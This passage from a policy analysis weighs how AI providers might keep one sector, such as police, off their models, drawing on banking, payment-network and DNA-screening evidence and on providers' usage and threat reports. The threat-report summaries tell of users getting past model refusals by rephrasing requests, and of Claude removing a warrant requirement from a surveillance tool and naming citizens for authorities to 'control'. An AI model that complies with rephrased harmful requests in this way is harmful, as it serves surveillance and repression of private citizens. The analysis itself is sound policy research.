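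Outsiders could learn little about customer checks from the approved list. A provider can easily restrict a model to 20 named customers if nobody else has access yet, and the criteria for choosing them were not published. The directive on foreign nationals is more informative because it excluded one group from products that were already on sale. Anthropic complied by withdrawing the products from everyone, presumably because it could not establish its users' nationalities in a few days. Police work would be harder to check than nationality, which is at least printed in a passport.

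### Objections and the providers' replies

Checks tie real names to what people type, a privacy objection that Wybitul acknowledged. BlueDot Impact notes that people may reveal sensitive things when they use AI as a therapist or close friend, but that these conversations seldom need the dangerous capabilities that justify a check. That is a fair answer for a biology programme, but not for a sector restriction on an ordinary chatbot. To find people using the chatbot for police clerical work, the provider would also have to verify those using it as a therapist.

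The objection is stronger for biometric data, because a person can replace a leaked password but not their face. TechRadar covered the first identity checks on Claude in April 2026. A privacy policy that took effect on 8 July allowed Anthropic to request an ID, a selfie and a facial geometry template from certain users. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reported criticism of Persona's data retention and of its ties to the investor Peter Thiel.

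Anthropic replies that Persona holds the images, that the contract limits what Persona may do with them, and that nobody uses them to train models. Anthropic can still look at the records when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal. It will also hand over data where the law requires it, which might worry a journalist who investigates the police.

Anthropic describes the July change as a benefit to users. A spokesperson said it applied to a small subset whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. Checking a passport helps if the company suspects that an account is fake or belongs to a child. It wouldn't help an insurer that a classifier has mistaken for a police force, because a passport doesn't show whether its holder works for an insurer or the police. A client contract or a claims handler's licence would be better evidence.

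Small and foreign users have more trouble proving they are legitimate. Anthropic's life sciences programme started with US organisations, although the company says it is working with the government to admit others. Independent researchers can get only the lowest tier of Anthropic's cyber programme. OpenAI accepts IDs only from supported countries, and its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have service agreements. Feldman and colleagues suggest that universities could sponsor outsiders and take responsibility for them. But they also think people without any institutional affiliation have little reason to use the most dangerous biological tools, unlike general-purpose language models, which much of the population can use legitimately. OpenAI argues that objective criteria such as identity checks are fairer than picking users by hand. This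 is probably true for users whose documents the system can read.

OpenAI's identity check can't verify some people's documents. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user's verification had locked after what the user described as a language mismatch in the automated reading of a document. A reply said that the user could not retry and that support staff could not reset the check. In *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, a business owner had verified a personal account first and then found that the same ID would not work for the company. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a user reported being refused without a reason after their ID had been accepted. These complaints can't show how common such failures are, but they are consistent with OpenAI's rules, under which one person can verify only one account or organisation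 and nobody can manually override a result.

OpenAI's main remedy for customers who fail its identity check is to let them keep their existing access. Anthropic allows several attempts at an identity check, then offers a help form, and lets rejected applicants to its cyber programme reapply after seven days. These are decent remedies when the check controls access to an extra function. If a provider used the same check to keep police out of its basic product, a user whose document couldn't be read would lose all access, and a seven-day wait could shut down a small business.

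### Why it is easier to unlock a function than to exclude a sector

Both kinds of check use the same documents but differ in who has to provide the evidence. Like the virologist with a biosafety certificate, a penetration tester who wants Red Team Access has to provide evidence to get it. To exclude police from a product open to all, the provider has to collect the evidence itself, and anyone it can't classify remains a customer.

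The number of checks also differs enormously. In the example of a million business accounts, 2,000 did police work. If only police wanted the restricted function, the provider could review those 2,000 as they applied, which would take about 333 hours at ten minutes each. Requiring every business account to show that it does no police work would take about 167,000 hours at the same pace, or about 84 years for one person. Software could handle most of the routine checks, but it would mainly identify police forces that registered under their own names.

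An access programme also lets the provider set conditions. Anthropic normally requires data retention from everyone in its cyber programme so that it can monitor what approved users do. OpenAI has warned that its most permissive models may come with limits for customers who have zero data retention or connect through third-party platforms. If a customer breaks a condition, the provider can switch off the function without affecting the rest of the account. Anthropic partly automates this. An organisation that exceeds its Red Team seat limit loses the programme in every workspace until it is back under the limit.

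A provider can gain some of these advantages for a sector rule by offering approved customers extra benefits. OpenAI, for example, could offer approved police forces a lower price or contract terms that satisfy the rules on criminal justice data. This would give a force with a careful procurement office a reason to identify itself, but not a detective who already gets good summaries from a personal account.

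## Field evidence from banking, payments and gene synthesis

Other industries had to keep out certain customers long before AI providers did, and researchers have tested several of these industries by posing as such customers. The results are mostly discouraging, but they show which conditions help keep such customers out.

### Asking for an anonymous company

A shell company has no real business and exists to hold assets such as bank accounts or property. Most are legal, but criminals can hide behind one that nobody can trace to its real owner. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, expects authorities to be able to find that owner. In practice, this depends on whether the firms that set up companies for clients ask for identity documents.

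In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested these firms by posing as 21 fictitious consultants. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and what documents the firm needed. Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a photo ID, and 22% asked for no identification at all.

The researchers varied the emails at random. The control version came from a consultant in a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. In the corruption version, the consultant lived in a country such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, a citizen of a country such as Yemen worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions cited the FATF rule, mentioned penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality. The table covers the international sample, in which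 only 63 firms were American. Firms missing from the table refused the business or asked for weaker identification.

| Version of the email | Offered a company with no ID | Asked for certified ID | Did not reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Cited the FATF rule | 9.0% | 16.9% | 48.6% |
| Cited the rule and penalties | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% |
| Offered extra money | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |
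| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |

A customer who looked corrupt was as likely as an ordinary one to get an untraceable company. The terrorism version of the email got fewer offers, partly because fewer firms answered it. About a third of the firms that answered asked for certified identification, whichever version they received. Some firms therefore responded to signs of risk by ignoring the customer, but hardly any checked more carefully.

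Findley and colleagues also conclude that many firms will break the rules for money, but the evidence for this is mixed. When the customer offered to pay extra, fewer firms asked for certified identification, but fewer also offered to provide a company without any identification from the customer. The second difference could be due to chance.

Telling firms about the rule made no clear difference, so ignorance of it was probably not the main problem. A threat worked better when it named an authority the firm had reason to fear. In a separate American sample, mentioning enforcement by the Internal Revenue Service cut the share of firms offering a company without requiring ID from 11.1% to 7.6%.

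The results also depended heavily on where the firm was. A customer would have had to approach about 25 firms in tax havens to get an untraceable company, but only about eight in developed countries. *Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, likewise found firms in rich countries less compliant. In the first study, several countries that regulate these firms had near-perfect records. Customer checks can evidently work if somebody also supervises the firms that carry them out.

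The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that offers with no ID rose slightly, from 8.7% to 10% of approaches, while demands for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two samples contained different firms, so the decline may not be real, but there was no sign of improvement after a decade of new rules.

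Many of those rules created public registers in which companies had to declare their real owners but didn't have to provide proof. One entry in the British register named the owner as Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. An AI provider that asks business customers to declare their sector but never checks the answers should also expect some false declarations.

The experiment is a good model for testing intermediaries that sell access to AI. A provider could have someone pose as a police contractor and see whether a reseller asks about the work. The provider can cut off a reseller that fails, a power FATF lacks over the firms in the study. But those firms only had to ask for a passport. A reseller enforcing a sector restriction would have to find out what a customer does and who that customer's own customers are, which is harder to verify.

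### Asking a bank for an account

Banks have more staff for customer checks than a small company-formation firm does, and regulators have fined some banks billions of dollars. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) tested whether banks were better at checking customers. They set up real shell companies and tried to open accounts for them at all the world's internationally connected banks. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) reported in *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) that the team used 12 companies and approached 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries.

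Some companies came from places associated with tax evasion, corruption or terrorist financing, and others from low-risk places such as New Zealand. Under the rules, banks must examine riskier customers more closely, but they treated high-risk and low-risk companies almost alike. The companies' stated revenue, which ranged from $500,000 to $30 million a year, also made little difference. Findley and colleagues suggest that banks may simply follow routines, since a bank weighing risk against profit should have responded to both risk and revenue.

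The terrorism signals did lead to more refusals and more unanswered inquiries. But ICIJ reports that banks seemed to prefer accepting or rejecting some kinds of high-risk customer outright to investigating them. About a third of the document requests from banks and intermediaries did not specify that the papers had to identify the real owner, so a representative's passport would have been enough.

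AI providers are likely to have the same problem with routine checks. A provider can easily add a form to its sign-up page with the question "Do you work for law enforcement?" and report that every customer completed it. But completed forms are not evidence that staff would notice a contractor whose website advertises software for detectives.

### How card networks label sectors

Card payments are the closest parallel to a sector restriction, because the card networks already classify every merchant by line of business, using a four-digit merchant category code. The International Organization for Standardization publishes the master list, and Visa and Mastercard maintain their own versions, as Vialet's *Merchant Category Codes (MCC) Explained* describes. The merchant's bank chooses the code.

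When someone pays an online casino by card, the casino's bank sends a request through the card network to the customer's bank. The request includes code 7995, for gambling. The customer's bank can decline every payment with that code without knowing anything about the bet. Many banks do so by default, according to the payments company PXP in *Time for a Level Playing Field for Regulated UK Gambling Payments*. *Merchant Authorization Controls (MAC)* explains that the US Department of Defense also blocks certain codes on its purchase cards.

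Networks can also use the codes to set conditions. Since June 2025, Mastercard has required gambling merchants in the United States, the Middle East and North Africa, and Asia-Pacific to verify or authenticate payments by methods such as the security code on the card. *What is the Mastercard monitoring program for gaming and gambling merchants?*, a help page from the payment firm Checkout.com, lists five codes covered by this requirement.

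A request to summarise a witness statement has no such code attached. AI providers could create one by assigning a sector to each business customer and requiring resellers to pass it on with every request. They can't use the existing merchant category codes, because those describe the seller. When a police force pays for an AI subscription by card, the code describes the AI company's business, not the force's.

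Merchants can also get the wrong code, by mistake or on purpose, which is called miscoding. An online pharmacy that registers as a cosmetics shop will pass a block on pharmacies. Alternatively, the pharmacy can route its payments through the account of a front business. The customer's bank then sees a payment to that business, with that business's code.

Card networks discourage both by penalising the merchant's bank. In Digital Transactions' *Miscoded Merchants Can Be a Seven-Figure Mistake*, a payments risk-management firm reports seeing penalties for miscoded merchants in the millions of dollars. Because the bank pays for miscoding that the merchant may have caused deliberately, it has a reason to check the merchant's actual business. An AI reseller that describes a police contractor as an insurance firm risks losing its access, but usually only if the provider finds out.

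### Acting against the pharmacies' banks

In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues studied what happened when card networks used these powers against sellers of counterfeit software and prescription drugs, who advertised largely through spam. Blocking the sellers' websites did little because they could replace a web address in minutes for a few dollars. Finding a new bank to accept card payments, however, could take weeks. In the team's previous study, three banks had handled payments for the sites advertised in more than 95% of the spam.

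In June 2011 Visa classified pharmacy merchants as high-risk, tightened the conditions for banks that took them on and increased its fines. Manufacturers began making test purchases from illicit sellers around the same time. Each purchase revealed which bank had taken the payment. The manufacturer could then complain to the card network, which told the bank to deal with the merchant or face penalties.

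McCoy and colleagues followed 25 pharmacy operations and 15 software operations for two years. The researchers attempted 676 purchases, of which 429 went through, and obtained data on about 170 complaints. Nearly all the accounts that drew a complaint stopped appearing within 30 days. The table shows what happened to the researchers' next purchases from a seller after one of its payment accounts disappeared.

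| Next purchase from the seller | Pharmacies, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacies, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No later purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints were effective at getting banks to drop pharmacies, but most of the pharmacies found another bank. They were no more likely to stop taking payments after a complaint than after losing an account for other reasons. Switching banks was expensive, though. Banks commonly withhold 10% of a high-risk merchant's revenue for three to six months, and a seller that lost its account could lose more than $1 million. Some pharmacy operations closed, and one advertiser complained on a forum that "Visa is burning us with napalm".

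The campaign against counterfeit software did more damage. One large manufacturer pursued every operation and complained about each new account as it appeared, so a bank that took on such a seller could expect trouble almost at once. In late 2011 a participant in an underground forum wrote that all the software operations had closed, but two had survived. They had stopped selling that manufacturer's products, which left it no grounds to complain.

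These comparisons are observational, because manufacturers chose whom to complain about, and the table includes only 16 software accounts with complaints. Some sellers had also learned to recognise test purchases, so a refused order did not always mean the seller had lost its bank. But the sellers' messages support the main finding, that persistent pressure on banks hurt sellers badly. Google (2015) later counted the disruption of payments to illegal pharmacies among its academic partners' successes. It said similar work on the supply chain for fake Google accounts had made the accounts 30–40% more expensive on the black market.

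The pressure also made the sector codes less reliable, because sellers could now lose their accounts over an accurate code. In 2010, close to 90% of the pharmacy payments had the right code. After Visa singled out the pharmacy codes, almost half of payments were miscoded over eight months, and about 70% in the last two of those months. Some sellers used front merchants, including an online wallet service and, for counterfeit software, a car rental agency in Spain. AI providers should expect the sectors their customers declare to become less reliable in the same way once customers can lose access over them.

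Sellers who tried to keep out the test buyers lost sales. One pharmacy operation began asking new customers for photo identification, and an advertiser reported that only about 10% of orders were being completed. Legitimate customers of an AI company might accept such checks more readily, since they aren't buying unlicensed medicine from a stranger, but some would also leave.

### What an AI provider could copy

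The test purchase is probably the most useful idea for an AI provider. Suppose a company sells a report-writing tool to police forces and hides this from the provider. An investigator could ask for a demonstration and type in a statement containing an unusual invented phrase. The provider could then search its incoming traffic for the phrase, and a match would identify the account behind the tool. This works because the vendor has to advertise and send each customer's text to the model, just as a pharmacy has to take each customer's payment. It wouldn't find a detective using a personal account, because the detective isn't selling anything an investigator could test.

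AI providers would find the card networks' leverage harder to reproduce. More than 95% of one large online pharmacy's revenue came through card networks, and sellers that switched to PayPal or Bitcoin did badly. A police force that loses one AI model has much better substitutes than those sellers had, including models it can run itself. Visa could also afford to lose a small bank in Latvia, whereas an AI provider would find it far more costly to stop selling through Amazon or Microsoft.

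Banks that take on merchants can also consult shared blacklists, such as Mastercard's MATCH, which lists merchants whose accounts other banks have closed for specified reasons. AI providers could share a similar list of police contractors that had lied about their work, so that a contractor expelled by one provider couldn't just move to another. A contractor could still evade the list by registering a new company, and an insurer listed by mistake would lose access to several providers at once. The list would therefore need a quick way to correct mistakes, preferably without separate appeals to each provider.

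### Lawful customers whom banks refuse

A bank can avoid the cost of telling good customers from bad ones by refusing the whole category, which bankers call de-risking. McCoy and colleagues note that many banks won't take on any merchant in lines of business such as online pharmacy, pornography or multi-level marketing. Banks that accept these merchants charge for the risk. A payment company that serves high-risk merchants may take 10% or more of each sale, while an ordinary shop might pay under 2%. On $1 million of sales, a lawful pharmacy could pay at least $80,000 more than an ordinary shop, and it may also have to wait months for another $100,000 that the payment company holds back.

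Gambling shows how a coarse label adds to the problem. Code 7995 covers both a casino licensed in Britain and an unlicensed website abroad, so a bank cannot use the code alone to block only unlicensed gambling. PXP's *7995*, published by a company with a commercial interest in the matter, notes that licensed firms must verify their customers, check whether they can afford to bet and monitor their transactions. A bank that blocks the code refuses payments to these firms too, although some customers want their bank to block all gambling.

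The bank experiment adds some evidence that banks would rather refuse customers than investigate them. But it measured replies to emails from strangers, so it can't show how many existing lawful customers lose their accounts this way. People who expect to be refused may never apply, and no bank's records would include them.

An AI provider would face the same temptation if a government fined it for every police account it missed. In the earlier example, a classifier flagged 1,900 police accounts and 9,980 others. Reviewing each account takes time, and a reviewer who wrongly clears one exposes the provider to a fine. If wrongly closing an account carries no penalty, closing all 11,880 may be the cheapest response. This would mostly harm the insurers, solicitors and reporters among the account holders.

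This is more likely for small accounts, whose fees can't pay for an investigation. Ansari contrasts large clients, who rent computing power to train models, with API users, who send huge numbers of small requests, often generated by software. A provider might spend an hour checking an insurer that pays $100,000 a year, but close the account of a freelance paralegal who pays $20 a month. A penalty for wrongful closures, or a deadline for restoring access, would make closing accounts without checking less attractive.

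### Disguised orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can screen both what a customer wants and who the customer is, as the think tank IFP points out. This makes their job simpler in one respect than an AI provider's. A provider trying to detect police work usually has to rely on who the customer is.

In an October 2023 test of gene synthesis companies, however, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered and received all the genetic material needed to recreate the 1918 pandemic influenza virus and the toxin ricin, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported. Of 38 providers, 36 shipped material for the virus. The team concluded that nearly all the screening then in use failed to reject lightly disguised orders. Esvelt wrote in *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that the material was surprisingly easy to obtain, even from companies that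 check orders for hazardous sequences. He proposed screening all orders and shipping hazardous sequences only to researchers whose work a biosafety authority had approved.

At the time, American companies screened voluntarily. NSCEB's *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024), a paper by staff of a US commission on biotechnology, noted that the government's guidance differed from the industry's and that no law required a company to act when an order raised concerns. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes a shift since then towards binding rules in the United States, with similar efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins attributes the American shift partly to security concerns in both parties and support from the industry.

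A White House policy issued on 5 November 2026 will require anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. It takes full effect in October 2027. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, these suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with approved software, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A government institute will test the suppliers and their software. Previously, companies vouched for themselves.

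The policy also penalises buyers, who can lose their funding and be barred from federal grants for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. A government could attach similar conditions to police grants, requiring forces to use AI only from approved suppliers and for approved purposes. That would give a police chief a reason to look for officers' personal ChatGPT accounts, which OpenAI can't easily connect to the force. The conditions would not apply to forces that don't take the grants, as the DNA policy does not cover privately funded laboratories. Bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole market, partly because careful suppliers now have to compete with those that skip it.

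The duty to report is harder to transfer to AI companies. DNA suppliers will report suspicious orders to authorities such as the FBI, and BlueDot Impact suggests that AI companies could report suspicious users to law enforcement. If the suspicious user is a police force, the report would have to go to someone else, such as a court, a legislature or an independent oversight body.

Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while lawful buyers should still get their material cheaply and easily. Sentinel Bio also wants companies and governments to limit what they disclose so that an attacker can't tell which suppliers are weak. An AI regulator would face a similar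 choice about publishing each provider's detection rate, because a contractor could use the figures to decide where to open an account.

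## What providers' own usage data and enforcement reports show

AI providers already publish usage studies, which count the tasks that people give a model, and enforcement reports, which describe accounts that the provider has closed. Both help to show what a provider could find out about its customers, although providers did not design either to measure how many police officers use ChatGPT or Claude.

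### Tasks and occupations in the usage data

The Anthropic Economic Index is a regular study of how people use Claude. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) again labelled conversations by task and linked each task to the occupation in which it is usually done. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts, such as whether the user wanted help with work, education or something personal. A provider could easily add a question about police work.

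Anthropic acknowledges that it can't conclusively identify users' jobs this way. OpenAI has come closer. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) linked a subset of users to publicly available employment data and found that work use was more common among educated users in highly paid professional occupations. A provider could use the same method to look for police officers, but it would miss any whose employment isn't public.

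A survey in the June edition of Anthropic's Index shows how far a person's job can differ from the tasks they bring to Claude. Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 users to samples of their sessions. Managers made up 23% of the respondents, but management accounted for only 4% of sessions, probably because managers use Claude mostly for other kinds of work. Computing occupations made up roughly 30% of both. Estimating the number of managers from task labels would therefore give a figure nearly six times too low, while an estimate for computing workers would be about right. The factor of six is rough because the survey left out infrequent users and only 12% of the linked respondents were women.

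Police officers' use of Claude, like managers', is probably counted mostly under other occupations. If a detective used it to summarise statements, draft letters and fix spreadsheets, most of that use would be counted as paralegal or clerical work.

The Index also covers only Anthropic's own apps and direct API traffic, so it misses police suppliers that use Claude through Amazon Bedrock. This is a serious gap for estimating police use, because vendors such as Axon have built their products on cloud platforms.

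Anthropic has also studied how a single profession, researchers, uses its models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), the company examined 207,049 sessions and found that data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions. Researchers have little reason to hide what they do, but police officers would have one once a provider had started closing their accounts, so a similar study of them would be less reliable.

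### Estimating a sector's share

A provider can estimate how many of its accounts belong to a sector without knowing which ones they are. It needs the share of accounts that its classifier flags, and the classifier's two error rates:

estimated share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

In the earlier example, the classifier flagged 11,880 of a million accounts, or 1.188%. Subtracting the false positive rate of 1% leaves 0.188%, and dividing that by 94% gives 0.2%, which is the correct share of police accounts even though five in six flags are wrong.

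The estimated number of police accounts depends heavily on the classifier's false positive rate. A provider would estimate about 940 accounts if it believed the rate was 1.1%, but about 3,060 if it believed the rate was 0.9%. Few providers are likely to know the false positive rate of a police classifier to within a tenth of a percentage point.

Changes over time are easier to measure, because a constant error largely cancels out. Anthropic now samples conversations continuously, and found that tax-related ones were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. OpenAI could use the same method to compare the share of conversations that look like police work before and after 20 November 2026, when its approval rule took effect. A fall would show that the rule had changed something, but some officers might have stopped mentioning their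 work rather than stopped using the model for it, much as pharmacies started using the wrong merchant codes after Visa singled them out.

### Eleven million banned accounts

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months. The table adds older figures from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and from its update for late 2025.

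| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The total number of banned accounts is a poor measure of misuse. Anthropic may ban an account for repeated violations of its usage policy, creation in an unsupported country, or other breaches of its terms of service. It doesn't publish how many bans fall under each reason or how many involve a particular sector. One person can also have many accounts, as did a man in Bangladesh who ran a fake-news operation and rotated through 29.

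Successful appeals against Anthropic's bans rose about 25-fold between the last two periods, while bans rose eightfold. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. About one appeal in ten now succeeds, so an insurer banned because Anthropic mistook it for a police force would have some reason to appeal.

The number of mistaken bans is much harder to estimate. Anthropic received only about 3.5% as many appeals as it issued bans. If all the bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million would have been mistakes. The real number is probably far lower, since someone who has opened a thousand fake accounts is unlikely to appeal each ban. But it is probably higher than the 42,000 bans overturned on appeal, because some innocent users will have moved to another provider instead of appealing.

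Anthropic can evidently sort its bans by reason. For a study of cyberattacks, it analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its automated safeguards and investigators had found these accounts. A provider that restricts use in a sector could publish the same kind of count for that sector, along with the number of customers it had wrongly identified as belonging to it.

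### Customers whose work broke the rules

Threat reports describe individual cases in much more detail. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, and warns that they aren't typical of misuse. Several depended on the customer's line of work.

In the case closest to the running example, Anthropic linked a group of accounts to a municipal cyber police unit in China, a police academy student and a local state security bureau. The police unit used Claude to query a government surveillance database and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. In one of the linked operations, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. After the user rephrased the request, Claude helped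 name ten private citizens for the authorities to "control". In another operation, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

Anthropic banned the accounts but did not report what first drew its attention to them or how long they had been active. The case gives little reason to hope that providers can detect routine police work from content. These users worked from official templates and wrote in the vocabulary of Chinese state security, which is far more distinctive than a request to summarise a witness statement.

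#### A consultant in Mali

In Mali, a single Claude subscriber built a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. Anthropic believes the subscriber was an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako. The system, called Lakana 360, was designed to monitor roughly 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. At the subscriber's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number.

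Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended the design work but did not affect the finished product. The intelligence service runs the system on its own premises and uses a local model to write the dossiers. A provider that wants to keep its model out of surveillance therefore has to catch the people building such tools before they finish.

Anthropic acted earlier against a commercial platform that analysed the social media posts of people in Iran and the Gulf, banning the account in June 2026 while the project was still a pilot. It found no evidence that the later stages had been used against real targets. It linked the account to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, a surveillance vendor. The platform closely resembled one in an S2T brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had found among leaked Colombian military files and described in 2023. Providers can thus learn from outside reporting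 what a company sells, which may not be clear from the company's prompts.

#### Freelancers who also built drones

A small group of freelancers, probably based in Russia, used Claude to write software for a swarm of explosive drones. The onboard model could choose targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval. Anthropic found the group through its own investigations into suspected weapons development. The freelancers opened their accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and started the drone work in mid-May. Anthropic's report covers activity disrupted by the end of August, so the drone work lasted at most three and a half months.

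Of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to the group, eight had done only ordinary freelance work, so a classifier that read those eight could not have recognised a weapons developer. Anthropic had to connect them to the ninth. This is normal for a contractor with one restricted customer and several others. A provider enforcing a use restriction could close only the account that broke the rule, but one enforcing a sector restriction would have to decide whether one drone project made the whole group part of the defence industry.

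#### Paperwork as evidence

OpenAI's best evidence about who its users work for has often come from work documents that users give ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT for help with a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also had it edit periodic status reports on what the reports called "cyber special operations". OpenAI learned from these reports that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without its model, as part of an effort involving at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

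OpenAI banned the account. ChatGPT's refusal seems to have had little effect on the campaign, partly because the operators also used Chinese models that they ran themselves. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) attributes the description of the wider effort to OpenAI's interpretation of the evidence the company gathered.

Other users have similarly revealed what they were doing or who they were. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes people who ran a set of fake social media personas and had ChatGPT polish work reports that showed how they tried to avoid detection. Workers at a scam centre in Cambodia asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Anthropic found that three Iranian propagandists hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers but repeatedly named their institutions and roles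 in conversation.

A classifier that detects police use should therefore cover more than casework. An officer who deletes the crime reference number from a witness statement may still use the same account to improve a performance review or a memo to the chief constable. But the reported cases are a biased sample. Providers identified these users because they had revealed where they worked, and users who never do so are less likely to appear in any report.

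Some people can't reveal their real employer because they don't know who it is. One of the two cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* is a supposed research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre's local employees apparently didn't know about the Russian connection and did their research in good faith. If a provider had asked them about their work, their honest answers wouldn't have revealed that connection.

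### Political campaigning as a test

Providers have restricted political campaigning for longer than most kinds of police work, so campaigning should offer the best evidence on whether sector bans work. OpenAI still prohibits it, and *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines it as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" that directly or implicitly advocates for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure.

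Despite its name, this rule is closer to a use restriction than a sector restriction. A party's accountant can presumably use ChatGPT to check invoices, while a union or company that mass-produces messages for a candidate breaks the rule. The definition also makes detection easier, because a provider can recognise praise for a candidate from the text. Scale is harder to judge, because a campaign can request one message from ChatGPT and send it to a million voters, and OpenAI would see only the one request.

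Anthropic has moved further from a sector ban. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) notes that until November 2026 the company's policy prohibited "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". The policy that took effect on 12 November dropped that line. Anthropic now concentrates on deception, such as fake supporters, hidden sponsors and automated calls that conceal their artificial origin. A campaign may use Claude to write a different letter for every voter in a district, as long as the letters are truthful and don't disguise who sent them.

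A case from Kenya shows how the two approaches differ. Anthropic banned a user who had Claude write tweets in batches of 50. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The user told Claude to make the tweets look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people, which breaks Anthropic's rules on deception. If the user had asked for 50 tweets attacking the opposition to post under a party's own name, Anthropic's new policy might have allowed it, but OpenAI's would probably have prohibited it.

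The same person used an identical template to promote shops and consumer brands, and could probably have truthfully described the business as marketing on a sign-up form. Anthropic found the account only after OpenAI tipped it off about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform.

Anthropic's internal detections did find a larger operation aimed at Malaysia. Investigators at Anthropic linked the operation to an Istanbul technology company that sold election manipulation as a service. The company's platform profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies and managed about a thousand fake accounts on X. Claude refused several requests, including one after it recognised a dossier as political defamation, but the users then negotiated milder wording and continued. They had presented the platform as a tool for fighting disinformation, so a provider that relied on declared purposes might well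 have approved it.

#### Tests from earlier elections

Early tests by journalists suggested that OpenAI enforced its ban poorly. In August 2023 the Washington Post got ChatGPT to write a message urging suburban women in their 40s to vote for Donald Trump, although OpenAI's rules at the time prohibited campaign material aimed at particular demographic groups. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended the developer of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a Democratic presidential candidate, shortly after the newspaper wrote about the chatbot.

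These tests are out of date because both the models and the rules have changed. The 2023 test also measured only whether ChatGPT would refuse. Even if ChatGPT answered one request, OpenAI could still have closed an account that made ten thousand more like it. To test that, journalists would have had to use ChatGPT as a real campaign would for several weeks.

#### The 2026 midterm elections

The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were an opportunity for a better test, because both companies still had their broader restrictions during the campaign. Anthropic's new policy took effect nine days after the vote. But the companies' threat reports contain little evidence about compliance. Anthropic's covers activity disrupted up to August. OpenAI's came out on 8 October and describes two foreign influence operations, so it can't show what American campaigns did with ChatGPT in the last weeks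 before the vote.

Researchers could still look for evidence outside the providers' records, such as the filings in which US federal campaigns must disclose whom they pay. These could reveal payments to AI companies or to consultants who advertise AI-written messages. A payment to OpenAI would not prove a violation, because the campaign might be using ChatGPT for permitted work such as bookkeeping. But the filings would give OpenAI a short list of customers to examine, which it lacks for police forces.

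### What an outside audit would need

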